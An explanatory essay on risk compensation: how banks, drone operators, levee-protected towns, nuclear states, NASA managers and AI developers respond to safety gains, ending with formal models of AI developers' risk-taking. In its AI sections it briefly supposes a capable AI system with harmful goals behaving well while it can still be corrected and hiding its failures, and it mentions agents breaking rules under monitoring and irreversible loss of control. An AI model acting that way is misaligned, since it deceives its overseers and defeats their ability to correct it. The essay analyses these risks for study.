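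The evidence that banks then lend more is weak. Transferring 1% of a bank's corporate loans in a quarter was associated with a rise in average loan growth from about 0.357% to 0.360%, a relative increase of only 0.9%. The result was significant only at the 10% level. Official capital ratios did not change, but capital fell relative to total assets, so banks apparently did not keep the freed capital as an extra buffer. They may have paid some of it to shareholders.

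Banks also monitored their borrowers less. After a transfer, they updated their estimates of a firm's chance of default 12 to 25% less often than other banks lending to the same firm. The drop reached 70% when a bank transferred its whole exposure. Updated estimates predicted defaults better, so the less frequent updates probably reflect a real decline in monitoring.

When a bank buys protection against loan losses and then monitors its borrowers less, that is moral hazard, even though the bank paid for the protection. Less monitoring can make a loss more likely, whereas a utility that hedges against a warm winter cannot affect the weather. In the median deal, investors cover losses up to 15% of the loan pool and the bank bears the rest, so the investors pay for most ordinary defaults.

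Some of the risk may also return to the banks. Osberghaus and Schepens found that banks were 57 to 66% more likely to sell these deals to investors they also lent to. They cite research showing that, before the 2008 crisis, banks often guaranteed loans they had sold to investors, so the sales reduced the capital banks needed without removing the risk.

### When people use a safer technology more

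A safer technology can spread in the same way that a hedged firm expands. Suppose delivery drones make 1 million flights a year and have 10 accidents, and a new design cuts the rate to 4 per million flights. If companies respond by flying twice as often, there are 8 accidents a year, so the extra flights offset 0.67 of the expected reduction in the yearly total. Each flight is still as safe as the engineers promised, people receive twice as many deliveries, and there are fewer accidents than before. Accidents exceed their old level only above 2.5 million flights a year.

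Even then, total risk depends on what the extra flights replace. At 4 million flights, the drones have 16 accidents a year. If the 3 million extra flights replace van journeys that would have caused 18 accidents, there are fewer accidents overall. If they are new journeys, there are 6 more accidents than before the redesign, some of which may injure people who never ordered a delivery.

Using a technology more is harder to justify when a single accident could do irreversible harm, because later benefits cannot make up for it. If each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an accident, the risk over 100 uses is about 10%. If engineers halve the risk per use and people then use the technology 400 times, the total risk rises to about 18%.

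## Levees, nuclear weapons and the behaviour of governments

A levee is a bank or wall that keeps a river or the sea off low-lying land. It makes each house behind it less likely to flood, and people may respond by building more houses there. Different government officials usually decide whether to build the levee, whether to allow the houses and who pays after a flood. Unlike a driver alone in a car, these officials can check one another, but each can also leave the consequences to someone else.

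### How a levee can make a flood worse

The American geographer Gilbert White began to doubt flood defences in the 1930s, while working for federal planning committees. In *Water Resources People and Issues* (1993), an interview with the historian Martin Reuss, he recalled wondering what flood works would lead to once the bulldozers moved in. His 1942 dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*, argued, in Reuss's summary, that flood works sometimes fail and can increase the damage if people have built on land they thought was safe. ASFPM's *Gilbert F. White, PhD* quotes him: "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man."

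Suppose a town has buildings worth $100 million. Each year it has a 10% chance of a moderate flood that destroys 20% of their value and a 0.5% chance of a severe flood that destroys 60%. A levee stops only the moderate floods.

| | Value of buildings | Average damage per year | Damage in a great flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | $100m | $2.3m | $60m |
| Levee, no new building | $100m | $0.3m | $60m |
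| Levee, town grows fourfold | $400m | $1.2m | $240m |

The levee should have cut average damage by $2 million a year but cuts it by $1.1 million, an offset of 0.45. Damage still falls on average, but a great flood does four times as much.

The offset also depends on how much the town would have grown without the levee. If the town would have doubled anyway, average damage without the levee would have been $4.6 million, and the offset is only 0.15. Tom Podany of the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds federal levees, told Claims Journal in 2009 that people in southeast Louisiana tend to build near the coast with or without protection.

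White wanted planners to look for the best use of a floodplain rather than try to minimise flood damage, because a field that floods now and then may still be worth planting. He also wanted them to compare levees with alternatives such as zoning and flood-resistant buildings.

In the 1950s White led a study of what had happened since the Flood Control Act of 1936. According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, the government had spent $4 billion on flood protection in 21 years, but average yearly losses kept rising about as fast as before. Some developers started building before work on the defences had begun. Knox (2022) cites a later estimate that American flood losses were 2.5 times as high in the second half of the twentieth century. But the country was also growing and getting richer, which would have raised losses regardless of how levees affected people's behaviour.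 White distrusted the national damage figures and preferred to look at how people were using the land.

Levees can also raise the risk for some people even without any new building. UC Davis describes research on the Sny levee system beside the Mississippi, which prevents about $51 million of damage a year, mostly to farming. Up to a third of the homes behind it faced a higher risk of damage than they would have without the levees, because a levee failure is so destructive. In the researchers' models, the levee also added up to 8 feet of water at Hannibal, Missouri. This risk displacement results from the way water flows, just as the danger from a heavier car results from its weight.

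### New Orleans

In New Orleans, the government counted on new building from the start. Hurricane Betsy drove more than 300,000 people from their homes in 1965, and Congress authorised new levees and floodwalls the same year. GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers* puts the original estimate at about $85 million and 13 years' work. Beatley (2009), in *New Orleans, Louisiana, and Resilience after Katrina*, quotes the planning scholar Raymond Burby, according to whom protecting existing buildings supplied only 21% of the benefits needed to justify the project. The other 79% was to come from development that the levees would make possible.

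Kates, Colten and colleagues (2007) report in *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina* that the project doubled the protected area. When Katrina struck in August 2005, several floodwalls failed and water covered about 80% of the city. Kates and colleagues attribute most of Louisiana's estimated 1,570 deaths to the disaster in New Orleans, and put the city's losses at $40–50 billion. In *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, Burby (2006) argued that the federal government had greatly increased the potential for catastrophic losses by trying to make a dangerous area safer, which he called the "safe development paradox".

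The 1965 project explains only part of the disaster. Burby, Nelson and Sanchez recount in *The Problems of Containment and the Promise of Planning* that by the 1950s New Orleans had already spread over most of the drained swamp between its old centre and the lake. Earlier pumps and levees had made that possible. The city's population also fell from about 628,000 in 1960 to about 437,000 just before Katrina, so some of the new suburbs must have moved existing residents onto lower ground rather than added new ones. Some of the floodwalls also collapsed before the water reached their tops. An analyst who assumed that the walls were as strong as designed would blame too much of the loss on development behind them.

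### Who gains and who pays

Burby also described a "local government paradox", in which a city's residents suffer most in a disaster but their local officials give too little attention to preventing one. Beatley notes that the last city plan for New Orleans before Katrina did not mention the flood hazard.

Money and timing help explain this. Suppose a new suburb brings a city $5 million a year in taxes and causes average flood damage of $8 million a year, of which federal insurance and relief cover $6 million. The city gains $3 million a year, while the country as a whole loses $3 million. If a major flood has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, an official who serves for eight years has only a 4% chance of facing one.

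Officials can also win votes after a disaster. In *Government's response to Hurricane Katrina*, Sobel and Leeson (2006) argue that politicians use disaster declarations and relief money for this purpose, and that relief agencies were too cautious after Katrina. These arguments are compatible because people may blame a relief official at once for a bad decision, whereas an official who approves a suburb has probably left office before it floods.

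Higher levels of government can restrain local ones. Florida passed laws to strengthen local planning and protect its wetlands, and in 1975 the county around Miami drew a boundary to limit its growth. Burby and colleagues compared US counties where natural barriers or growth boundaries limited the supply of land, and found that property losses in disasters were much lower in states that required local plans to deal with hazards. However, their figures leave out flood damage to homes, which the federal government mostly insures, so the study is better evidence for planning in general than for controls on building behind levees.

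Checks between agencies are less useful if they come late. White recalled a 1937 presidential order that required federal agencies to tell one another before starting new reservoirs or drainage schemes. But the agencies could wait until they were almost ready to begin, when the others had little influence.

### National estimates

*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) covers thousands of American levee systems and about 70 years of land-use records. After a levee was built, urban growth accelerated more in the floodplain behind it than in the surrounding county. The effect was stronger in the central and western states, and later reversed. Ding and colleagues suggest that regulation may have caused the reversal, though developers may also have run out of good land. Comparing each floodplain with its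 county accounts for local booms, but officials may still have built some levees because developers already had plans for the land.

The levees that followed the 1936 Act protected about 5% of the country's land. In *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, Ouazad and Kahn (2025) compared neighbourhoods on either side of the levee boundaries over several decades. House prices rose on the protected side, but population density rose in some versions of the analysis and fell in others. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since a spacious suburb covers a lot of land with few people.

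Ouazad and Kahn also simulated what happens when a government cannot bind its successors, a problem the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott had described in 1977. A government might prefer that nobody live on a floodplain, but once people have built houses there, it will want to protect them, and people build because they know this. In the simulation, a government that could commit itself built levees and then let them gradually decay, to avoid drawing in more people. A government that could not commit built a much larger system, and three to four times as many people moved onto the floodplain. These are model results, and the measured changes in density do not confirm them.

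Marking a flood zone on a map may encourage building just outside it, even though the boundary, like the painted crosswalks, gives no physical protection. American rules restrict development in areas with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* reports that 24% of the country's developed land lies in zones immediately next to these areas. But towns have long been built near rivers, so this figure alone does not show that people trusted the boundary.

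### The stability–instability paradox

Levees stop common floods but can make a rare one worse. Nuclear weapons may have the opposite effect on war, preventing the largest wars while making small ones more likely. The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out this idea in *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror* (1965). If two states can each retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither gains by striking first. Both may then expect a war fought without nuclear weapons to stay that way, and feel freer to start one. Researchers call this the stability–instability paradox. Snyder also saw a case for the opposite result, because fear that a small war could escalate step by step might deter states from starting one.

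Even if the paradox is real, the offset could be small. Suppose nuclear deterrence lowers the yearly chance of a war that would kill 50 million people from 1% to 0.1%, but causes a border war every year that kills 5,000. Deterrence then prevents 450,000 deaths a year on average and adds 5,000, an offset of about 0.01. If each border war also has a 0.5% chance of growing into the larger war, that adds another 250,000 deaths a year on average, and the offset rises to 0.57. The size of the offset therefore depends mostly on the chance of escalation, which nobody can measure well.

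In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) tested statistically how nuclear weapons affect conflict between pairs of states. Disputes and war were more likely when only one of the two states had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war fell steeply, but the states took more risks in less intense disputes. Rauchhaus read this combination as support for the stability-instability paradox.

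Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), disputed earlier work that implied two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using methods better suited to rare events, they found that such pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war, and not significantly more or less likely to clash at lower levels.

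The disagreement is hard to settle because there are few cases. If hostile neighbours fight a war once every 200 years on average, 100 years of records for nuclear-armed neighbours would show no war about 60% of the time, even if the weapons made no difference. States also build nuclear weapons partly because they have dangerous rivals, so frequent clashes between nuclear-armed states may result from the rivalry rather than the weapons.

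Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, objects that the earlier studies compared nuclear states with non-nuclear ones, whereas Snyder's paradox is about the stability of the nuclear balance between states that already have the weapons. Trager argues that conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has a stronger incentive to strike first, as the paradox implies.

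In *No paradox here*, Goldsmith and Bailo estimated how much two states that acquired nuclear weapons would have fought without the weapons. They built this estimate, a "synthetic counterfactual", by combining the records of other pairs of states. They found the evidence for the paradox far from conclusive.

### India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani soldiers had secretly occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove most of them out by July 1999 in fighting that killed hundreds on each side, but it did not send its army across the line.

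On Snyder's reasoning, Pakistan took the risk because it did not expect nuclear war, much as a driver speeds up when the road feels safe. The political scientist Paul Kapur has argued almost the reverse, that Pakistan, as the weaker state, wanted to change the border and relied on the danger of nuclear war to keep India from a full-scale response and to draw in foreign mediators. A more stable nuclear balance would encourage such risk-taking on Snyder's account and discourage it on Kapur's.

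Neither account fits perfectly. Pakistani officers had proposed similar operations before the 1998 nuclear tests, and their leaders had refused. The Kargil operation may have gone ahead because of the tests, or because different people were in charge. A few generals planned it, and how much the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, knew is still in dispute. If they kept him poorly informed, the decision is better evidence of a missing check on the generals than of how Pakistan as a whole judged the nuclear risk.

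On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and over the next few days each side attacked the other's military bases with missiles and drones. They agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

Supporters of the paradox can point out that two nuclear powers were willing to bomb each other's territory. Sceptics can reply that the two countries stopped after four days, perhaps because they feared escalation. India had also carried out smaller cross-border raids in 2016 and 2019 without starting a larger war, which may have taught its leaders that they could respond more forcefully. Accurate missiles and drones, and public anger in both countries, could explain the fighting without the paradox. The two clashes show that nuclear weapons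 do not prevent limited war, but they do not show that the weapons caused either clash.

### How governments differ from drivers

Governments respond to incentives at least as openly as individuals do. The officials who planned the New Orleans levees included the expected development in their calculations, so they resemble Peltzman's calculating driver more than most real drivers do. But a driver who takes more risk shares the danger, while the officials who approve a suburb may not live there and the leaders who order a raid seldom take part in it. Moral hazard and risk displacement therefore arise more easily for governments than for drivers.

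Governments and citizens also trust protection they cannot test for themselves. Claims Journal reported that once federal officials certify a levee, people behind it can buy cheaper flood insurance and build lower to the ground. The certificate leads them to drop other precautions. If it is wrong, they may not find out until a storm.

Physical sensation matters much less with levees than with cars. Building often followed levees, probably because people learned about the protection from maps, insurance prices and building permits. Elvik's reasoning about brakes and airbags implies that people should hardly respond to a levee, because they can't feel its effect on a dry day.

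Drivers form habits over thousands of trips, but a government may face a major flood or a nuclear crisis only once in a generation, often with new people in office. Organizations can still grow used to a danger that has not yet caused a disaster. They do so through shared rules and routines, which can outlast the people who first accepted the risk.

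## The Space Shuttle and the limits of learning from accidents

NASA lost two Space Shuttles and their crews to faults it had already seen on earlier flights. In January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's booster rockets. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the Shuttle broke apart on its way home. Managers had grown less worried about these faults because earlier flights with similar damage had ended safely, but those successes had not made the next flight any safer.

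### Burnt seals

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in sections, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint, the second as a backup for the first. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. A 1977 test showed that pressure opened the joint slightly instead of closing it, and a NASA engineer called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. NASA kept the design, and the damage to the rings gradually got worse.

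| Date | What happened | How NASA responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a ring by 0.053 inches on the second flight | The top-level review before the next flight did not discuss it |
| December 1982 | NASA accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup | It waived the rule that required a backup |
| February 1984 | Gas damaged rings in two joints | It accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
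| January 1985 | Gas got past the first ring on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F | It accepted the risk |
| April 1985 | A ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed | It placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

One safety check made the damage more common. Engineers tested each joint by pumping air between the rings, but the air could blow holes in the putty that shielded them from hot gas. The joints between booster sections had damage on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of flights after NASA raised the test pressure. As with heavier cars, the measure could do harm without anyone taking more risks.

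Challenger's joints were at about 31°F at launch, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The night before, managers had looked at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and seen no pattern. They left out the flights without damage, and including them would have revealed a pattern. Gas had damaged the rings on all 4 flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include the four coldest was about 1 in 300.

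The Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the recent O-ring problems or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. It thought they would probably have waited if they had known all the facts.

### Falling foam

Foam covered the Shuttle's large external fuel tank to keep ice from forming on it. The original design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, because the Shuttle's heat-protection tiles were very fragile. But debris did so much damage on the first flight, in 1981, that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that Shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, and that staff came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

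In 1988 Atlantis survived partly by luck after debris from a booster knocked off a tile and exposed the metal underneath. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander later said that heat might have burned through without it. Mission control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera during the flight. After the foam strike on Columbia 14 years later, managers declined to request pictures of the wing.

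Some of the largest pieces of foam came from a ramp near where the Shuttle was attached to the tank. In October 2002, a piece about 12 inches long broke off this ramp and hit a booster. NASA had classified every earlier loss it knew of from the ramp as a formal anomaly, which staff had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers ordered a study instead, and they flew two more missions before the study was due, the second of which was Columbia's last flight.

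According to a briefing before the first of those missions, foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. But the ramp lost foam on only about 10% of flights, so most of the 112 gave no evidence of what a large piece could do. Even after a later search of old film, investigators knew of only six such losses before Columbia's last flight. Even if each loss had a 1 in 10 chance of destroying the Shuttle, there would be a 53% chance that none of the six did.

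NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not shed foam on the next flight. The Board objected that this calculation left out three known losses and counted flights without usable pictures as flights with no foam loss.

### How success wears down safety margins

In 1988 the management researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken argued that repeated success leads organizations to trim their safety margins. Engineers add a margin because they are unsure how a machine will behave. After many successes, managers start to see the margin as waste and reduce it, which saves time or money. If nothing breaks, they reduce it again. They see the savings immediately but may not see the added risk until there is an accident.

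The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Challenger inquiry, described how NASA relaxed its standard for the Shuttle's main engines. NASA at first approved an engine to run for a given time only if two test engines had run twice as long without failing. For one set of turbine blades, it eventually allowed 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had found cracks after that long in an earlier test. It then argued that a cracked blade had not failed unless it broke.

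Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three" for the booster seals, because gas had eroded a ring to only a third of the depth at which it would fail. Feynman compared this to a new bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under normal traffic. The bridge has no safety margin, because its designers did not expect the beam to crack at all.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book on the Challenger launch. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that organizations gradually accept departures from their own safety rules because of production pressure, poor communication and workplace culture. On this account, people don't have to gamble knowingly, since each decision may look like a small step from the last.

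The Columbia investigators applied Vaughan's term to both accidents in a chapter called *History As Cause* (2003). According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote that chapter herself, so it is weaker support for her theory than it seems.

Risk compensation explains only part of what happened. The NASA official who approved the 1983 waiver recalled that the booster had seemed "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme, so at least some managers felt safe. But Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that the seals could cause a catastrophe. Managers were also under pressure to keep to a schedule, which can lead people to launch even if they don't feel any safer. This pressure was particularly strong in 2002, when delays would have held up the International Space Station.

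The inquiries also worked backwards from a disaster, which makes the warnings easier to recognise. NASA relaxed its rules for cracked turbine blades in much the same way, but the cracks never destroyed a Shuttle. Two accidents cannot show how often it is reasonable to accept an unexpected fault.

### Experiments on near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They gave the manager credit for good luck, with ratings about as high after a near miss as after a success, but different after a failure.

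In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt the risk was lower, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If NASA staff reacted the same way, calculating the odds more carefully would not have been enough to make them cautious.

How people interpret a near miss also matters. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, calls near misses "resilient" if people credit good precautions and "vulnerable" if they credit luck. An engineer could have interpreted Atlantis's missing tile either way, noting that the Shuttle had survived the loss or that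 the tile had come off in a fortunate place.

Becoming bolder after a near miss can be reasonable. If a ship expected to sink in heavy seas comes through a storm undamaged, its crew has some evidence that it is stronger than expected. But people can draw too much confidence from a few near misses, and the experiments are better evidence that they do this than of how much it contributed to either Shuttle loss.

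### Why 24 successes prove little

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight as high as about 1 in 100, while management put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Managers had seen 24 successful Shuttle flights before Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th.

If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.99^24, or 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was 99.98%. These chances are so close that the record was weak evidence about which estimate was right. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have ended up only 56% confident in the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. It would have taken about 300 straight successes to make a risk of 1 in 100 implausible by the usual 5% standard, and about 300,000 to do the same for 1 in 100,000.

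By the time Columbia was lost, two of 113 Shuttle flights had ended in disaster, or about 1 in 57. If the risk per flight were 1 in 100, the chance of two or more losses in 113 flights would be 31%, compared with less than one in a million if the risk were 1 in 100,000.

NASA had better evidence than its own short record. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that careful selection of parts and inspection might bring the rate for a mature rocket a little below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two boosters, so even at 1 in 100 for each, the risk of a booster failure would be about 1 in 50 per flight. NASA officials replied that the other rockets carried no crew, and that success on crewed flights was "necessarily" close to certain. Carrying a crew might be a good reason to build safer boosters, but it did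 not show that the Shuttle's boosters were safer.

People also tend to misjudge rare events when they learn about them from experience. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues had some people read the odds of simple gambles and others learn them by sampling the outcomes on a computer. Those who sampled tended to give rare outcomes too little weight, while those who read the odds tended to give them too much.

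Small samples explain much of the difference. Someone who samples a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. NASA's managers were in a similar position after 24 flights, but their mistake was more serious because they had seen damaged seals and could have used them to estimate the danger.

### A disaster that leaves no second chance

Drivers who trust their brakes too much usually have a near miss or a minor collision long before they kill anyone. Banks that take too much risk lose money, and regulators can tighten the rules for those that survive. NASA grounded the Shuttle after each loss and redesigned the part that had failed. These corrections help keep offsets below 1 in the older cases. After an irreversible loss of control over an AI system, nobody could make such a correction, so people could keep taking more risk until that loss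 occurred.

Suppose an AI company releases 30 systems and doubles the risk it accepts after every five releases without a disaster. The first five each carry a 0.1% risk of an irreversible loss of control.

| Releases | Risk per release | Chance of no disaster so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.1% | 99.5% |
| 6–10 | 0.2% | 98.5% |
| 11–15 | 0.4% | 96.6% |
| 16–20 | 0.8% | 92.8% |
| 21–25 | 1.6% | 85.6% |
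| 26–30 | 3.2% | 72.7% |

By the end, each release is 32 times as dangerous as the first, yet the company still has a 73% chance of a perfect record. That chance would have been 97% if the company had never relaxed its precautions, so a perfect record is likely either way. But the company can see the delays and lost customers that caution causes, just as Starbuck and Milliken's managers could see the cost of their safety margins.

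Fear of a single catastrophe might instead make AI developers more careful than drivers. Developers know about loss of control over AI only from descriptions, and in Hertwig's experiment people who relied on descriptions gave rare outcomes too much weight. But developers also gain experience with every harmless release, and the experiment does not show whether description or experience has more influence when people have both. The Shuttle case is discouraging, because managers became more willing to accept damaged seals even though NASA's own paperwork listed "loss of mission, vehicle and crew" as the result of a failed booster joint.

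Another objection is that AI developers do get feedback, because AI systems often fail in small ways, as several incidents in 2026 showed. If a large failure would be a worse version of these small ones, developers can learn from them without suffering a catastrophe. NASA could have learned this way from the shuttle's seals, since erosion first appeared more than four years before the accident and the link with cold weather was visible in NASA's records.

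Researchers disagree about whether small AI failures resemble the failure they fear most. Some expect problems to grow gradually as systems become more capable, which would give developers time to respond. Others worry that a capable system with harmful goals would behave well while people could still correct it. The failures people noticed would then come mostly from systems less able to hide them, and fixing those could create confidence without removing the main danger.

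The booster seals support both views. Joints like the one that destroyed Challenger had already shown damage, but the weather was far colder than on any earlier launch. NASA's calculated limit on erosion, 0.090 inches, applied only if the first ring sealed. When a ring in the nozzle joint failed to seal in April 1985, gas eroded it to almost twice that depth. The milder cases were evidence of a real problem but a poor guide to how bad it could get.

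Small failures also help only if developers treat them as warnings. A company whose monitoring catches an AI agent breaking a rule may conclude that the monitoring works, when the company may just have been lucky that time. It can check by searching old records for similar cases that the monitoring missed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had NASA review its pictures of past launches, and NASA found two losses of foam from the ramp that nobody had noticed.

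## Formal models of how AI developers respond to safety gains

Nobody can observe how AI developers behave after an irreversible disaster, so economists have tried to predict how they would respond to safer technology. Their models assume that developers, much like Peltzman's drivers, weigh the benefits of riskier behavior against the danger. Depending on the assumptions, this behavior can offset anywhere from none of the safety gain to much more than all of it.

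### Trammell's model of a single developer

The economist Philip Trammell set out one of the simplest models in 2024. Other people first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which covers both how capable its AI system is and how widely it deploys it. The chance that everyone survives is

P = e^(−C/S)

Survival is certain when C is zero and becomes less likely as C rises. More safety work (S) slows that decline, so if S doubles, the developer can double C at the same risk.

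If everyone survives, the developer gets C + k, where k is the value it puts on life without the system. If there is a catastrophe, it gets 0. It therefore chooses C to maximise

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

As C increases, the second factor grows at the proportional rate 1/(C + k) and the first shrinks at the proportional rate 1/S. The developer stops where the two rates are equal, which gives C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, the developer builds nothing. The table uses k = 1, and its last two columns also cap C at 3.

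| Safety work S | C chosen, no limit | Survival | C chosen, limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |

Raising S from 2 to 4 would have raised survival from 61% to 78% if the developer had kept C at 1. Instead, the developer triples C, and survival falls to 47%. Measured by the chance of catastrophe, the offset is about 1.8. The developer still gains by its own standards, because its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89.

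C triples because the developer wants C + k to double along with S, and k stays at 1. If k were 0, C would only double, survival would be 37% at every level of S, and the offset would be exactly 1. If nothing limits C, safety work raises survival only when k is negative, which means the developer considers life without the system worse than the catastrophe. With k = −1, raising S from 2 to 4 raises survival from 22% to 29%. Trammell thinks a positive k is more plausible.

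### Which assumptions drive the result

Trammell assumed that the developer responds to safety work that others have already finished. If it had to commit to C first, later safety work would make everyone safer. Real developers take time to respond, so a safety gain lowers risk until they do. He also assumed that the developer does no safety work of its own. A real company might respond to outside research by cutting its own safety budget, much as the factory with new machine guards could dismiss its inspectors, and that would add to the loss.

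The basic model's assumption that the benefit of C has no upper limit matters much more. With the limit of 3, safety work still lowers survival at first, but once the developer reaches the limit, further safety work only raises it. Survival is back to 61% when S reaches 6. Trammell compared this with aviation. Hardly anyone would have flown in planes as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, so better planes led to more crashes by making flying popular. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because pilots had little to gain from flying recklessly.

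The exact survival formula matters less than which systems the safety work protects. If survival were 1 − C²/S and k were 0, the offset would again be exactly 1, with survival fixed at two-thirds. But suppose S is 2 and a new technique makes systems up to C = 1 as safe as they would be with S = 4, while more capable systems stay as dangerous as before. The developer then has no reason to go beyond 1, and survival rises to the full 78%. Trammell concluded that compensation is a reason to favour safety work on systems that companies are about to deploy anyway. He acknowledged other reasons to work on the most capable systems, which may need safety work more.

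A developer's mistaken beliefs can be as harmful as its incentives. If S is 2 but the developer wrongly believes that an alignment gain has raised it to 4, it chooses C = 3, and the true chance of survival is 22% instead of 61%. Tests that corrected this belief would raise the chance of survival back to 61% without making the technology any safer.

### The objection about restraint

Restraint is the gap between what a developer does and what it would do if safety were no concern. A developer already at the limit of 3 shows no restraint, so it cannot take more risk when S rises. The main reply to Trammell's model was that real AI developers are close to this position. If they are going nearly as fast as they can and continue to do so, they will not offset safety work by taking more risk.

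The same critic argued that safety work could also be useful in a world of strong restraint. The greatest danger there might come from whichever developer most underestimates the risk and presses ahead. Much technical safety research helps developers agree on how large the risks are, which would make such an outlier less likely.

Trammell largely agreed that safety concerns were not holding developers back much in 2024. He expected this to change if systems came to offer enormous benefits together with large risks. Fear of a catastrophe would then keep developers from going nearly as far as they otherwise would, so they would have much to gain from going further whenever the technology became safer. He compared this to heroin, which causes fewer deaths than alcohol partly because its danger deters most people from using it. If heroin became as safe as alcohol, so many more people might use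 it that it would eventually kill more than alcohol does.

The objection is reasonable, but whether it applies depends on why a developer isn't going faster. A company that lacks chips or money will not speed up because its systems become safer, but one that is holding back a finished system for fear of an accident might release it right away. The two may look equally slow from outside. The model also assumes that people adjust precisely to risk, but players in the laboratory AI race barely responded when the danger changed.

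### The safety–performance tradeoff

Competition can lead developers to offset much of a safety gain even when they would benefit little from more capable systems in themselves. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled companies that can make a system perform better by accepting more risk. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of the model with Trager, describes the effect of an alignment breakthrough that every company can use. The breakthrough makes a system with the same performance safer, but each company can then take more risk to outperform its rivals, which can cancel the whole safety benefit.

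In a simplified example, two developers choose performance levels p₁ and p₂, and S is the amount of safety work. Each developer's chance of winning a prize is its share of total performance, and the chance of avoiding a disaster that destroys the prize is e^(−(p₁ + p₂)/S). Each developer does best at p = S/2 if the other does the same. Total performance then equals S, so it rises in proportion to safety work, and the chance of avoiding disaster stays at 37%. The developers gain nothing from the extra performance, since each still has an even chance of the prize.

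The result changes when developers reach what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, beyond which better performance is too expensive. Suppose neither developer in the example can go above p = 1.

| Safety work S | Performance of each developer | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 1 | 61% |

The first doubling of S doesn't make companies any safer, but the second has its full effect. This is the same point as the objection about restraint, and it implies that small safety gains help most when companies care so little about safety that they are already at the boundary. If companies are moderately careful, only a large gain is sure to make them safer.

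Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that safety gains would make total risk higher than before. In this model, that happens only if the safety gain works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. But the boundary may shift, because safety research can also help companies build better-performing systems. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a larger difference to the chance of winning.

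Another version of the tradeoff is about the price of computing power, or compute. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance:

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

In this model, α measures how quickly extra compute improves safety, β measures how quickly it improves performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Cheaper compute lets developers do more safety research, but it also lets them build systems that are harder to make safe. If the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β and less likely when θ is smaller.

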